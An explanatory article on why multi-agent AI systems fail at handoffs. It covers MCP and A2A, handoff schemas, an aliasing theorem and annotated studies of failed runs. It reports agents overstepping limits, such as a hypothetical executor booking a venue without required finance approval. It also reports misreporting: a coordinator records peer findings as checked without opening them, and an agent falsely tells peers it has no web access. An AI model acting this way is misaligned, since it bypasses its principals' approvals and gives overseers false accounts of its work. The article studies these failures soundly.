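# Communication protocols and handoff schemas as the cause of failure in multi-agent AI systems

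## How AI agents exchange work

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide work among themselves and pass each other tasks, findings and permissions in messages. A protocol is the set of shared rules for those messages. It specifies which messages an agent may send, in what form and order, and what they commit the parties to. When such a system fails, the cause may be inside one agent, whose model misread a clear instruction, or in the exchange, for instance because the message format had no place for a fact the next agent needed. The two can look the same from outside, since either way some agent does the wrong thing. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what each agent received and how it got there.

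### Agents, context windows and handoffs

An agent is a language model together with the software around it, called the harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness selects the model's input, offers it tools (a web search, a database query, a function that sends an email), runs the tool calls the model writes, and feeds the results back for the next step. This loop runs until the model writes that the job is done or the harness stops it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

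At each step, a model works from its context window, the text that the harness supplies for that step. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of earlier tool calls. The model has general knowledge from training but no other memory of the job, so a fact about the job can affect what it does next only if the fact is in the window or the model can get it with a tool.

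In most multi-agent systems, each agent has its own context window, which is a large part of the appeal. A research agent may read eighty pages and run thirty searches, and copying all of that into the next agent's window would cost money and bury the few lines that matter. So at a handoff, when one agent passes work to another, the harness usually carries over only a short text or record, called the handoff artifact. The receiving agent doesn't see the rest of the work, such as the options the sender rejected, a footnote that raised doubts, or a remark the user made four steps earlier. Some developers give their agents a shared transcript or folder, so the receiver can look further if something prompts it to. Agents at different companies rarely have this, because neither company wants to expose its internal records.

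### One request, three agents

Suppose an office manager asks such a system for a meeting room in Lyon, for 60 people, on 11 and 12 March, at no more than €9,000, and adds that the finance department must approve before anyone signs. A planner agent splits the job in two. It tells a researcher agent to find a room and an executor agent to book whatever the researcher recommends. The researcher compares twenty venues, gets one of them to hold a room, and writes to the executor:

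> Salle Bellecour is the best fit. It seats 60, is available on both days, and costs €8,400 in total. They are holding it until Friday, so I suggest booking soon.

Every statement in this message is true, and it summarizes the search quite well, but it does not mention finance approval. The planner may not have told the researcher about the approval, or the researcher may have treated it as someone else's responsibility. The executor has not seen the office manager's request, and since it has a booking tool, a clear recommendation and a deadline, it will probably make the booking.

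The same handoff could take the form of a record with named fields, written here in JSON, a common plain-text notation for data:

```json
{
  "action": "book_room",
  "venue": "Salle Bellecour",
  "dates": ["2027-03-11", "2027-03-12"],
  "price_eur": 8400,
  "hold_until": "2026-12-11",
  "approval": { "from": "finance", "status": "pending" },
  "notes": "Step-free access is by the rear door only."
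}
```

Behind a record of this kind there is normally a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields a message has, what type of value each one takes, and which of them the sender must fill in. For the booking record it might look like this:

| Field | Type | Required |
|---|---|---|
| action | one of a fixed list of words | yes |
| venue | text | yes |
| dates | list of dates | yes |
| price_eur | number | yes |
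| hold_until | date | no |
| approval | record with the fields "from" and "status" | no |
| notes | text | no |

Ordinary software can check a message against the schema before any model reads it. A record fails the check if its price is missing or reads "about eight thousand", but it passes without the approval field, because the designer of this schema made that field optional. The executor then cannot tell whether the booking needs no approval or the sender forgot to fill in the field, so it is hardly better off than with the free text. The designer could fix this by making the field required and adding "not needed" to the permitted values. Every sender would then have to give an answer, although no schema check can establish that the answer is true.

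The advantage of free text is that it can carry information no designer foresaw, such as the remark about the rear door, so many schemas include a notes field. But designers decide once, before any agent runs, which facts get their own required fields, and that decision applies to every later handoff.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

Two public standards now cover much of this traffic. The older one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an AI application to tools and data. It has three participants. The host is the AI application; the MCP documentation gives the coding agent Claude Code and the desktop program Claude Desktop as examples. The server is a program that offers tools or data, such as a company calendar or a booking system. The client is the component of the host that connects to one server. In the Lyon example, the executor's harness would be the host, and a server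 would provide the booking tool.

Client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, an older, simple convention for calling a function on another computer. A request contains a method name, its parameters and an ID number. The response contains the same number and either a result or an error.

A typical exchange begins with the client asking the server for its tools, by the method `tools/list`. The server returns a list in which every tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The host places these descriptions in the model's context window, and they are usually all that the model knows about the tool. When the model decides to use one, it writes out the tool's name and arguments, and the client sends them on. Without its metadata, the request looks like this:

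```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_room",
    "arguments": {
      "venue": "Salle Bellecour",
      "dates": ["2027-03-11", "2027-03-12"]
    }
  }
}
```

The server books the room and returns a result, which the host adds to the context window for the model's next step. If the server first requires a confirmation or a missing detail, it returns a result of type `input_required` with its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. A developer who anticipated the question could have a booking server use this step to check whether finance has agreed.

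Descriptions of MCP from 2025 are out of date on one major point. In earlier revisions, the client and server began with a handshake and then maintained a session. The current revision, 2026-07-28, removed both. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, each request is now independent and includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. The client can still ask for the server's capabilities in advance by calling `server/discover`, but it doesn't have to. A server that has to remember something between calls issues a handle, a short reference that the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. The maintainers found that this works better than session state hidden in the transport, because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. However, the model also has slightly more to keep track of in its context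 window, and it can lose the handle there.

### How the Agent2Agent protocol works

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers an agent's exchanges with other agents, including those that another company built and runs. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) divides an exchange into five steps.

The client, the agent that wants something done, first fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a JSON document normally kept at a fixed address on the provider's web domain. The card gives the agent's name and description, the addresses and connection types the agent accepts, the ways a client can prove its identity, and a list of skills, each with a description and often some example requests. An agent that routes work will choose its partner largely by these skill entries. Ghumare (2026) remarks in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the examples on a card are closer to product copy than to documentation.

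In the third step the client sends a message made up of one or more parts, each holding text, a file (as raw data or a link) or structured data. The remote agent may reply immediately with a message. For longer work it creates a task, a unit of work with an identifier and a state, which the client follows in the fourth step. A task starts as submitted and then becomes working. It can pause as input required or authentication required until the client supplies what is missing. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no further messages. The client can poll for the current state, keep a connection open to receive updates, or register a web address to which the remote agent posts them. In the last step the client receives the result as one or more artifacts, A2A's term for the output of a task. This term is narrower than "handoff artifact" as used above, which also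 includes the client's opening message.

The published schema specifies the structure of a message but leaves the two parties to decide what a message about a booking should contain. Google Cloud's reference documentation, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, requires a message to have an identifier, a role that marks which side sent it, and its parts. References to related tasks and a general-purpose metadata field are optional. The researcher's three friendly sentences about Salle Bellecour would be a valid A2A message as a single text part. The full record would also be valid as a data part, with or without its approval field.

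A2A requires a client to state the protocol version in a header on every request, and it treats a request without the header as version 0.3, whatever the latest version is. The booking schema had no rule like this for messages that didn't mention approval.

A2A also treats remote agents as opaque on principle, so each side knows only what the other chooses to send. Inside a single system, agents limit what they share mostly for efficiency. According to Ghumare, an A2A client receives a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

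A restaurant example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts both protocols, shows how they divide the work. A manager agent uses MCP to query the restaurant's own inventory system and A2A to ask a supplier's agent for an ingredient. The supplier's agent may take several turns to handle the request and may propose a substitute. The choice between the protocols depends on the kind of interaction and has little to do with the code behind it, and one system can offer both interfaces. In the Lyon example, the executor would reach the company calendar through MCP and a venue's own sales agent through A2A. Its exchange with the planner and the researcher might well use neither. When one team builds all three agents in one program, the framework can pass text directly between them.

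### Specification, SDK, application and model

People who say that "MCP failed" or "A2A failed" may have any of four things in mind.

A protocol's specification is the document that states its rules. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* names a single machine-readable file as the authoritative definition of all data objects and messages. It requires SDK authors to generate their versions from that file and not to edit them by hand.

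An SDK is a software library that implements the protocol so that developers do not have to. It has its own bugs and release schedule. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* reports that the official Java library for A2A took six months and seven pre-releases to reach its first general release, which came out after version 1.0 of the specification. Libraries also differ in how strictly they enforce the protocol. A2A allows a streamed reply to be either a single message or a task followed by updates. Ghumare reports that a server tolerated a mix of the two under version 0.3, but that the same mix raises a runtime error under 1.0. An application could therefore start to fail after a library upgrade even if nobody had changed its code.

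Specification and practice can also differ on whether a call waits for the task to finish. A copy of the A2A specification on one developer's site requires the operation that sends a message to return immediately. In Ghumare's guide to version 1.0, the same call waits by default until the task finishes or pauses. The copy may come from a different stage of drafting, but a developer who relied on it would still see a twenty-minute research job time out and might blame the remote agent for being slow.

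The application is what a developer builds on top of the SDK: the harness, the prompts, and the choice of what enters the context window. The standards mostly don't cover this layer. According to its documentation, MCP covers only the exchange of context and leaves the application to decide how to use the model and manage the context it receives. Under MCP, a host may place a tool's result in the window whole, cut it after the first thousand words, or have another model summarise it.

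The model is the last level, and it reads whatever information the other levels have preserved. If a record contains "approval: pending", one model will stop and ask, while another may treat the word as a formality and go ahead.

The unwanted booking in Lyon could have started at any of these levels, and the venue's invoice would be the same in each case. The format may have had no field for approvals, the library may have dropped an optional field it did not recognise, the harness may have trimmed the record, or the model may have read "pending" and booked anyway.

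### From FIPA to the Agentic AI Foundation

Standards for messages between software agents are older than language models. In 1996 a group of companies and universities set up the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which later published an agent communication language. Every FIPA message had to name the act it performed, such as inform, request, propose or refuse, and the standard used formal logic to define these acts in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. But outsiders could not inspect an agent's beliefs, so they could not check whether it had used "inform" correctly. FIPA became part of the IEEE, the engineers' association, in 2005, and its language was used mostly in research. Language models changed the problem because they can read message content written in ordinary sentences rather than a formal language. By 2024 developers mainly lacked the infrastructure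 to connect agents and carry messages between them.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI first supported it in March 2025, in its library for building agents, and added support to ChatGPT's developer mode that September. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. A2A 1.0 was released on 12 March 2026, and it changed so much that Ghumare considers almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, wrong at the level of individual fields. According to Rijo, the stable version by November 2026 was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

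The Linux Foundation set up a more specialised body, the Agentic AI Foundation, in December 2025. MCP was already part of it when A2A joined on 17 August 2026. Axios first reported the move in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation's backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

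### How widely developers use the two standards

MCP is now ordinary infrastructure. Its maintainers put monthly downloads of the main SDKs at nearly half a billion in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase within the year. These figures overstate the number of people who chose the protocol, because automated builds download packages repeatedly and many other packages install the MCP library without the developer requesting it.

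Accounts of A2A's adoption differ by source. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports growing enterprise use, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists native support in the clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft and production use in supply chains and finance. However, product support is easy to announce and doesn't show how much the protocol is used. An audit by the website veda.ng compared downloads from the main Python package registry over the 30 days to 9 August 2026 and found 328 million for MCP and 14 million for A2A. It also checked 28 large consumer and business websites for Agent Cards and found none. LinkedIn and Netflix returned ordinary web pages at the address where an Agent Card would be.

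According to the audit, a crawl of this kind misses private deployments, and a large consumer brand has little reason to let strangers' agents in. The result is different among companies that sell programming interfaces. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish a card. Of these, 258 conform to version 1.0 of the specification and 163, or about 39%, do not.

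Eon, a cloud data company, had built an assistant out of several specialised agents and needed to move three of them out of the shared program. Its engineers chose A2A over writing a separate interface for each one. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that they would choose it again, although the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it.

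Handing work to an agent outside a single program, as Eon does, still seems to be less common than keeping it inside one. Dougherty (2026), a developer who favors the A2A protocol, wrote in September in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that its use remained low and that even state-of-the-art multi-agent workflows still ran on a single machine. If that is right, most handoffs between agents today follow a format chosen by a framework's developers or a single development team, not a public standard. Much of the evidence on failed handoffs comes from such systems.

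## What it means for a protocol to be at fault

The unwanted booking in Lyon could have started in the specification, the SDK, the application or the model. To narrow this down, an investigator can consider what the acting agent could have known when it acted, rather than how foolish the final action looks. If the agent had enough information to choose a right action, it made the mistake. Otherwise, the investigator has to look further back, at the messages and the rules behind them.

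### The aliasing theorem

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) formalizes this idea. The world may be in any of several situations. In each situation x, some actions are valid, and C(x) is the set of them. Validity can cover any rules that matter to the task, such as permissions, budgets or deadlines. The agent sees only an observation y, which for a language-model agent is the content of its context window. Several situations may produce the same y.

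The Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem then states that an agent can always act validly exactly when, for every observation, all the situations that could lie behind it share at least one valid action. In symbols, for every y:

C(x₁) ∩ C(x₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅, where x₁, x₂, … are all the situations that produce y.

The proof uses a policy, a fixed rule that assigns one action to each observation. If the policy never fails, the action it assigns must be valid in every situation that produces the observation, so it lies in the intersection of those situations' sets of valid actions. Conversely, if none of these intersections is empty, a policy that picks an action from each one will never fail.

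Heng calls situations that look the same to the agent aliased. When two aliased situations need different actions, any action the agent picks will be wrong in one of them. With k aliased situations whose valid actions do not overlap, even a randomized policy cannot guarantee a success rate above 1 in k. The theorem holds however intelligent the agent is, because it covers every way of choosing an action from an observation.

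A corollary extends the result to teams. Agents that only talk among themselves cannot learn anything beyond what their combined observations contain. Each message depends only on what its sender saw and on earlier messages, so two situations that look the same to every agent lead to the same conversation and the same final action.

### Study I: hiding one event

Heng tested the theorem on 40 tasks with the model gpt-6-sol. In each task, the model read a log of 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted and re-applied changes to one shared parameter. It then had to name the current version. The last event was one of three operations, each of which left a different version current. When the model could see that event, it solved all 40 tasks in every set-up. Heng then hid the event, which made the prompt identical in all three cases, so a blind guess would be right about 13 times in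 40.

| Set-up, with the last event hidden | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 13 of 39 |
| A query tool that cannot reveal the event | 13 of 40 |
| A query tool that can read the event | 40 of 40 |
| One added sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 |

None of the results from 12 to 17 is significantly above chance. A companion study gave 80 new tasks to two models from another company. With the event hidden, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 to 21 tasks and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 solved at most 6, compared with about 27 expected by chance. Both solved all 80 when the prompt stated the current version. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku answered with the version that was current before the hidden event, which would have been correct if the event had changed nothing.

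Heng built these tasks to meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so they don't show how often real agents face such a choice. The tasks also required an answer, even though the model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden. In most real jobs, an agent that unsure could stop or ask someone.

### Three verdicts

The theorem holds for any observation, whether one agent's or a whole team's. Applying it first to the team and then to the agent that acted gives three possible verdicts on a failure. These verdicts follow from the theorem and its corollary, but Heng does not state them in this form.

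1. Take everything that all the agents saw, put together. If the situations consistent with it share no valid action, the team lacked the information. No message format could have helped, and only a new observation from outside would have.
2. If those situations do share a valid action, take what the acting agent had in its context window. If the situations consistent with that share no valid action, the exchange failed. The team had the deciding fact between them, but it did not reach the agent that needed it.
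3. If the situations consistent with the acting agent's window do share a valid action, and the agent took an invalid one, the agent chose wrongly.

No protocol failed in Study I. It belongs under missing information, because Heng hid the event from every role. The study shows what an agent can do without a fact, and the added sentence shows how much one good message helps.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment in which the failure comes almost entirely from the protocol. One agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely types and each agent may report only its estimate of the probability that they match, both will correctly report 50% whatever they saw. Telling each other the types would settle the question. On 60 cases of this kind, some with capacity and temperature limits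 as well, the best way of combining the probability reports gave 44 right answers, while forwarding the underlying facts gave 60. Two of the three models tested reported exactly the right probabilities, so their reports fell short because the format left out facts needed for the answer.

*Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of coordination among up to 100 agents, counts a wrong answer as a computation error only if the logs show that the agent had received all the data.

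### Approval granted or missing

Suppose the hold on Salle Bellecour expires tonight, and the executor has only the researcher's three friendly sentences, which would be the same whether or not finance had approved the booking. The office manager wants the room if finance has approved the booking, and forbids anyone to sign if it hasn't.

| Action | Approval granted | Approval missing |
|---|---|---|
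| Book now | valid | not valid |
| Let the hold lapse | not valid | valid |

No action is valid in both columns, so the executor cannot be sure of acting correctly. If it books without finance's approval, what was at fault depends on where the approval status was recorded. If the status was only in a mailbox that no agent could read, the team lacked the information. If the planner had it but the executor did not, communication between them failed. If the executor's context window contained "approval: pending", the executor chose wrongly.

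Suppose the venue will extend any hold by a day, free of charge. Extending the hold is valid whether or not finance has approved, so the intersection is no longer empty. An executor that books without approval has now chosen wrongly, even though the message it received is no better. Heng notes in an appendix that there is no impossibility if a conservative action is valid in every aliased situation.

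A right to ask back has the same effect, provided that someone can answer. Heng proves that queries help exactly when some sequence of them splits the aliased situations into groups that each share a valid action. In Study I, the tool that could read the hidden event solved everything, and the tool that could not read it did not help. So if the planner knows that approval is pending, and the executor could ask but doesn't, the executor is at fault. If the planner doesn't know either, the right to ask changes nothing. In *Silo-Bench* the most common failure, at 37.2%, was answering too early. In one run an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. It could have reached the rest, so by this criterion the agent was at fault.

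The verdict therefore depends on which actions count as valid, so the investigator has to settle that first. If doing nothing always counts as valid, no protocol can be at fault, because an agent can always do nothing. Asking raises a similar problem. An executor that asked about every conceivable condition before every step would never break a rule it had not heard of, but it would fail to get the room. It seems fairest to count asking as valid only where the protocol provides for it or where something in the agent's context window shows that a question is open.

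Agents seldom ask about rules they have no sign of. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in all, and made each task's goals, context or constraints ambiguous or left them out. When the constraints were unclear or missing, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. *AM-Bench* estimates that most of these violations would remain even if the agents had received full answers to the questions they asked. The gaps were in the task itself rather than in a message between agents, but the executor in Lyon is in much the same position.

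### Where an exchange breaks

A failed exchange does not by itself show that the protocol was at fault. Suppose a log shows that the planner had information that approval was pending and that the executor booked anyway, with no fallback and no one to query. At least four different sequences of events could have produced that log.

| What happened | What the executor had | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
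| The schema has no approval field, or an optional one that the sender left empty | nothing about approval | the specification |
| The schema requires the field, but the library let a message through without it | nothing about approval | the SDK |
| The sender wrote "granted" | a false statement | the sender |
| The sender wrote "pending" and the executor booked | the deciding fact | the receiver |

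A protocol is inadequate when it does not give the receiver what it needs to act rightly, even if every party follows it correctly. This can happen when the specification does not require the sender to include a fact the receiver needs. A specification can also be underspecified, so that its rules allow two readings that call for different actions. The schema for the Lyon booking is underspecified because its approval field is optional.

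When the specification contains the rule but the library does not enforce it, the library has a conformance gap. The specification is adequate on this point, and rewriting it would not help the library's users.

When a sender makes a false entry or leaves one out, the same criterion applies to the sender, because sending a message is also an action. If the planner never told the researcher about finance, the researcher had no reason to mention it, and the investigation moves back one handoff. Sometimes the sender had the information and still left it out. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, the agent with a question was supposed to send it first so that its partner could look up the answer, but the model Gemma left the question out in 32 of 50 exchanges.

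Everyday use of the theorem also leaves a gap when an entry is false, because an executor that takes every field as true rules out the real situation. An investigator could include situations in which the sender made a mistake, but then hardly any message would establish anything. In practice a receiver has to be able to rely on a field unless it has some reason to doubt it, so the sender is normally to blame for a false entry.

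Receiving models sometimes ignore information in the handoff. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) examined 114 continuations in which the handoff recorded that an address update was already complete. In two of them, the receiving model performed the update again. Comparing the record with the model's next action was enough to show that the receiver was at fault.

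The criterion is less precise when information arrives in a form that is hard to use, because a protocol can then be badly designed without being at fault in the strict sense. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With more room to reason, it answered all 25. It also answered all 25 when its partner knew the question beforehand and sent only the entry it needed, using a quarter of the message budget. The three errors count as the agent's because it had all the information it needed, but a better exchange would have prevented them.

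In the strict sense, a protocol is at fault if the team had the deciding fact but the acting agent would still have had no action it could be sure was valid, even if every party had followed every rule. Otherwise the fault lies with whoever broke a rule, or with the receiver. Heng uses "protocol" more broadly. When a team fails on a distinction that its joint observation contains, Heng calls the failure "one of protocol, not an impossibility", which would include failures caused by a careless sender under good rules.

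In one of Heng's examples, three agents work on the same beam. Design converts its length from metres to millimetres, Fabrication converts the millimetres to inches, and Cost converts the inches back to metres. Fabrication divides by 25 instead of 25.4, so a beam of 1 metre becomes 1,000 millimetres, then 40 inches (it should be 39.37), and finally 1.016 metres. Each figure looks plausible, and Heng uses the example to show that checks between neighbouring agents can miss an error that appears only when the final length is compared with the original. Whether the protocol is at fault depends on what the agents agreed. If the agreed conversion table contains 25, Fabrication followed the rules and the protocol is wrong. If the table contains 25.4, Fabrication or its software broke a correct rule. If the agents never agreed on a factor, the specification was incomplete.

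The three verdicts suit failures in which one agent takes one invalid action. They fit less well when each step is valid but the combined result is not, as when Heng's teams overspent a shared budget while the running total was visible.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit, shows how easily a broken rule can be mistaken for a missing one. *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a news release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, gave the explanation most people remember, that one team used English units while the other used metric. This sounds as if the two teams had never agreed on a format.

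NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes a failure in which the teams had agreed on the units for a data file, but a program used the wrong ones. The spacecraft regularly fired its thrusters to slow its internal flywheels, and each firing nudged it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated these nudges and wrote them to a file, which the navigators used to work out the trajectory. A Software Interface Specification fixed the file's format and required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. The navigators assumed that the file met the specification, so they underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. They had planned a first closest approach of 226 km above Mars, but later calculations put it at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum the spacecraft could survive.

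The team had the right figures. The software on board used metric units correctly, and the spacecraft routinely sent its own results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch, so the exchange failed. The specification still passes the test, because the navigators would have had correct numbers if everyone had followed it. The fault was in the sending software, and the investigators named its use of the wrong units as the root cause.

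Nobody had enforced the rule either, so a better-written specification would also have gone unread. The investigators found no sign of a complete end-to-end test of the program, and a later NASA safety bulletin (2009) concluded that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly.

The receivers also share some of the blame. Format errors had made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within about a week of starting to use them, in April 1999, the navigators could see that something was wrong with the data. The project had a formal procedure for reporting anomalies, which in effect let receivers question what they were sent, but the team relied on e-mail. The team also had a possible fallback, a last course correction that could have raised the orbit. They discussed it shortly before arrival but had not prepared it, and by then the onboard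 sequence left no time for it.

The navigators' measurements could hardly detect most of the thrust because it acted at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, but the navigators still had five months to ask questions. A failure this long involves many decisions, and the criterion applies to each one separately. NASA's investigators similarly listed eight contributing causes in addition to the root cause.

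### The argument for blaming the protocol

Set out in full, the case against a protocol has six premises.

1. The acting agent could not tell apart situations that shared no valid action.
2. No agent in that position, however capable, can be sure of acting validly.
3. The rest of the team had the fact that would have told the situations apart.
4. Every party followed the protocol's rules.
5. A workable change to the rules would have brought the fact to the acting agent.
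6. If a failure occurs although everyone followed the rules, and a workable change to the rules would have put the agent in a position to avoid it, the rules are at fault.

It follows that the protocol is at fault. Premise 2 follows from the theorem. Premise 1 will usually be the most contested because it depends on what counts as valid, and a fallback or a right to ask for clarification can overturn it. Premises 3 and 4 can be checked against the record. Premise 4 is false for the Mars Climate Orbiter, so the argument does not show that the protocol was at fault in that case.

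Premise 5 needs evidence, preferably from an experiment that changes the message and keeps the agent the same, but even a successful experiment can mislead if taken alone. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), repairing a faulty handoff message eliminated forbidden actions, but telling the executor to check for authorization worked nearly as well, even with the message unchanged. If either repair works, the success of one doesn't show which part was at fault, so Premise 1 has to establish that. Premise 6 is a judgement about responsibility, and anyone who thinks agents should look beyond the rules will resist it.

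### "A more capable agent would have coped"

This objection is sometimes correct, and the criterion already allows for it. If a safe fallback existed, or someone could have answered a question, a better agent would have used that option, so the agent chose wrongly. If no such option existed, even an agent with perfect reasoning, which the theorem assumes, would fail in one of the aliased situations.

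General ability is also a poor guide to whether an agent will take the safe option. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models, none newer than spring 2026, on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should do the job in one version of each pair and decline or ask in the other. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models got 80.6% of the first kind right and 59.1% of the second, and a model that solved a task was no more likely to hold back on the other version. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool result had already shown it. Newer Claude and Gemini models had become much better at holding back, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at it while getting better at solving tasks.

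The remaining part of the objection is that a capable agent can guess well. If finance approves 19 of every 20 bookings, an executor that always books will be right 95% of the time, and Haiku's tendency to assume that nothing had changed might work in an office where little changes. A team may reasonably accept that error rate. But the one booking in 20 that finance does not approve still goes wrong because the message did not contain the approval status, and a better guesser would not have prevented it.

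### "A protocol does nothing by itself"

It can seem mistaken to list a protocol among the causes of a failure, because a protocol is a document. Agents send the messages, harnesses trim them, and tools make bookings.

Ordinary investigations do count rules and omissions as causes. NASA's definition of a root cause includes a failure to act and refers to what a policy, practice or procedure could have controlled. This is practical, because if changing a rule changes the outcome while the agents stay the same, the rule made a difference. In Chu and Shen's connector task, changing what the agents were allowed to send raised the score from 44 to 60, while the models and the facts stayed the same. Calling a protocol the cause in this sense means that it has a defect, much as a junction without a stop sign does. It doesn't mean that the protocol is to blame, and it leaves open who should have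 noticed the defect.

The objection does point to a real difficulty, because every message omits thousands of facts, and some unlikely chain of events could make any of them decisive. An omission should count as a defect only if the protocol was meant to carry that kind of fact and its designers could have foreseen that the receiver's action would depend on it. A booking schema meets both conditions for approvals, but A2A doesn't, because it leaves the content of a booking message to the two parties. If a booking message sent over A2A lacks an approval status, the defect is in the schema the parties agreed on, or in their failure to agree on one.

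## How often studies of failed runs blame the exchange between agents

Researchers have annotated thousands of failed multi-agent runs, and many of the failures involve the exchange between agents. Depending on the study and the counting method, such failures account for about a third of all failure labels, occur in more than half of the recorded runs, or are the initial failure in only 8% of failed runs. None of these figures measures how often a protocol caused the failure. The annotators mostly recorded where a failure became visible, and few checked what the acting agent had received or whether all the agents had followed the rules.

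### MAST and its changing shares

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which most later work uses. Human experts read traces, the logs of complete runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. System design failures include disobeying the task specification, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment failures include not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Task verification failures are stopping too early and checking badly or not at all.

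The human annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model used as an annotator reached 0.77. The published collection now has 1,642 traces.

Other papers quote different shares because the paper went through several versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* quotes the shares from an early version with just over 200 traces. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) still gave roughly the same shares in July 2026. The latest version of the paper gives a somewhat smaller share for misalignment. Rong He (2026) also counted the collection again by trace in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*.

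| Group | Share of labels, early version | Share of labels, latest version | Share of traces with such a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | 44.2% | 58.1% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | 32.4% | 53.3% |
| Task verification | 21.3% | 23.5% | 55.2% |

The first two columns divide up the labels and add up to about 100%. The last column doesn't, because a trace can have labels from all three groups. About a quarter of the traces have no labels.

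These rates come from traces of older models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, so they are a poor guide to how often a system built in late 2026 fails. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to three newer models and found that wrong verification best separated failed traces from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed and 14% of successful traces with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. In half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs, therefore, this failure mode was present but did not cause failure.

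### Agents that work for different principals

The taxonomy is of little use for agents that represent different people or companies, because the systems it was based on mostly served one principal. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs in which each agent had its own principal. The runs cover 488 scenarios, nearly half of them legal work. The others include customer records, security incidents, software releases, auctions and contract negotiations. Some principals share a goal, while others compete.

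Each agent ran in an isolated container with its own documents, tools and credentials. It could list the other agents, send them messages and wait for replies, but it could not see their files. The models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, were much newer than those in MAST. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared what the agents wrote with the containers' records, and scored the final document separately from each agent's conduct.

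The A²-Failures taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four groups: discovery and delegation, grounding and consistency of records, verification, and conduct. Three findings held for every model and scenario.

Agents contacted a peer mainly when the task's wording told them to, even though they always had a directory of peers. In one legal task, the lead agent had two documents and wrote that a third, a commitment letter, was not available for review. One of the three agents in its directory had the letter, but the lead contacted none of them. The lead's memo still scored 0.74 out of 1.

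No agent in any of the traces checked a peer's factual claim by reopening a document or repeating a query, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. In one run, a coordinator with web access recorded a peer's findings with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four outlets. The findings happened to be true. In another run, which scored zero, the only agent with a working route to the web found its built-in browser blocked and told the others that it had no access, although a shell command would have worked.

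Checks did happen where the procedure required them. Before one software release, a mandatory comparison of two versions of a model showed a large discrepancy, and the release went ahead only after later rounds showed none. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a team of this kind is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol or some other mechanism does the checking.

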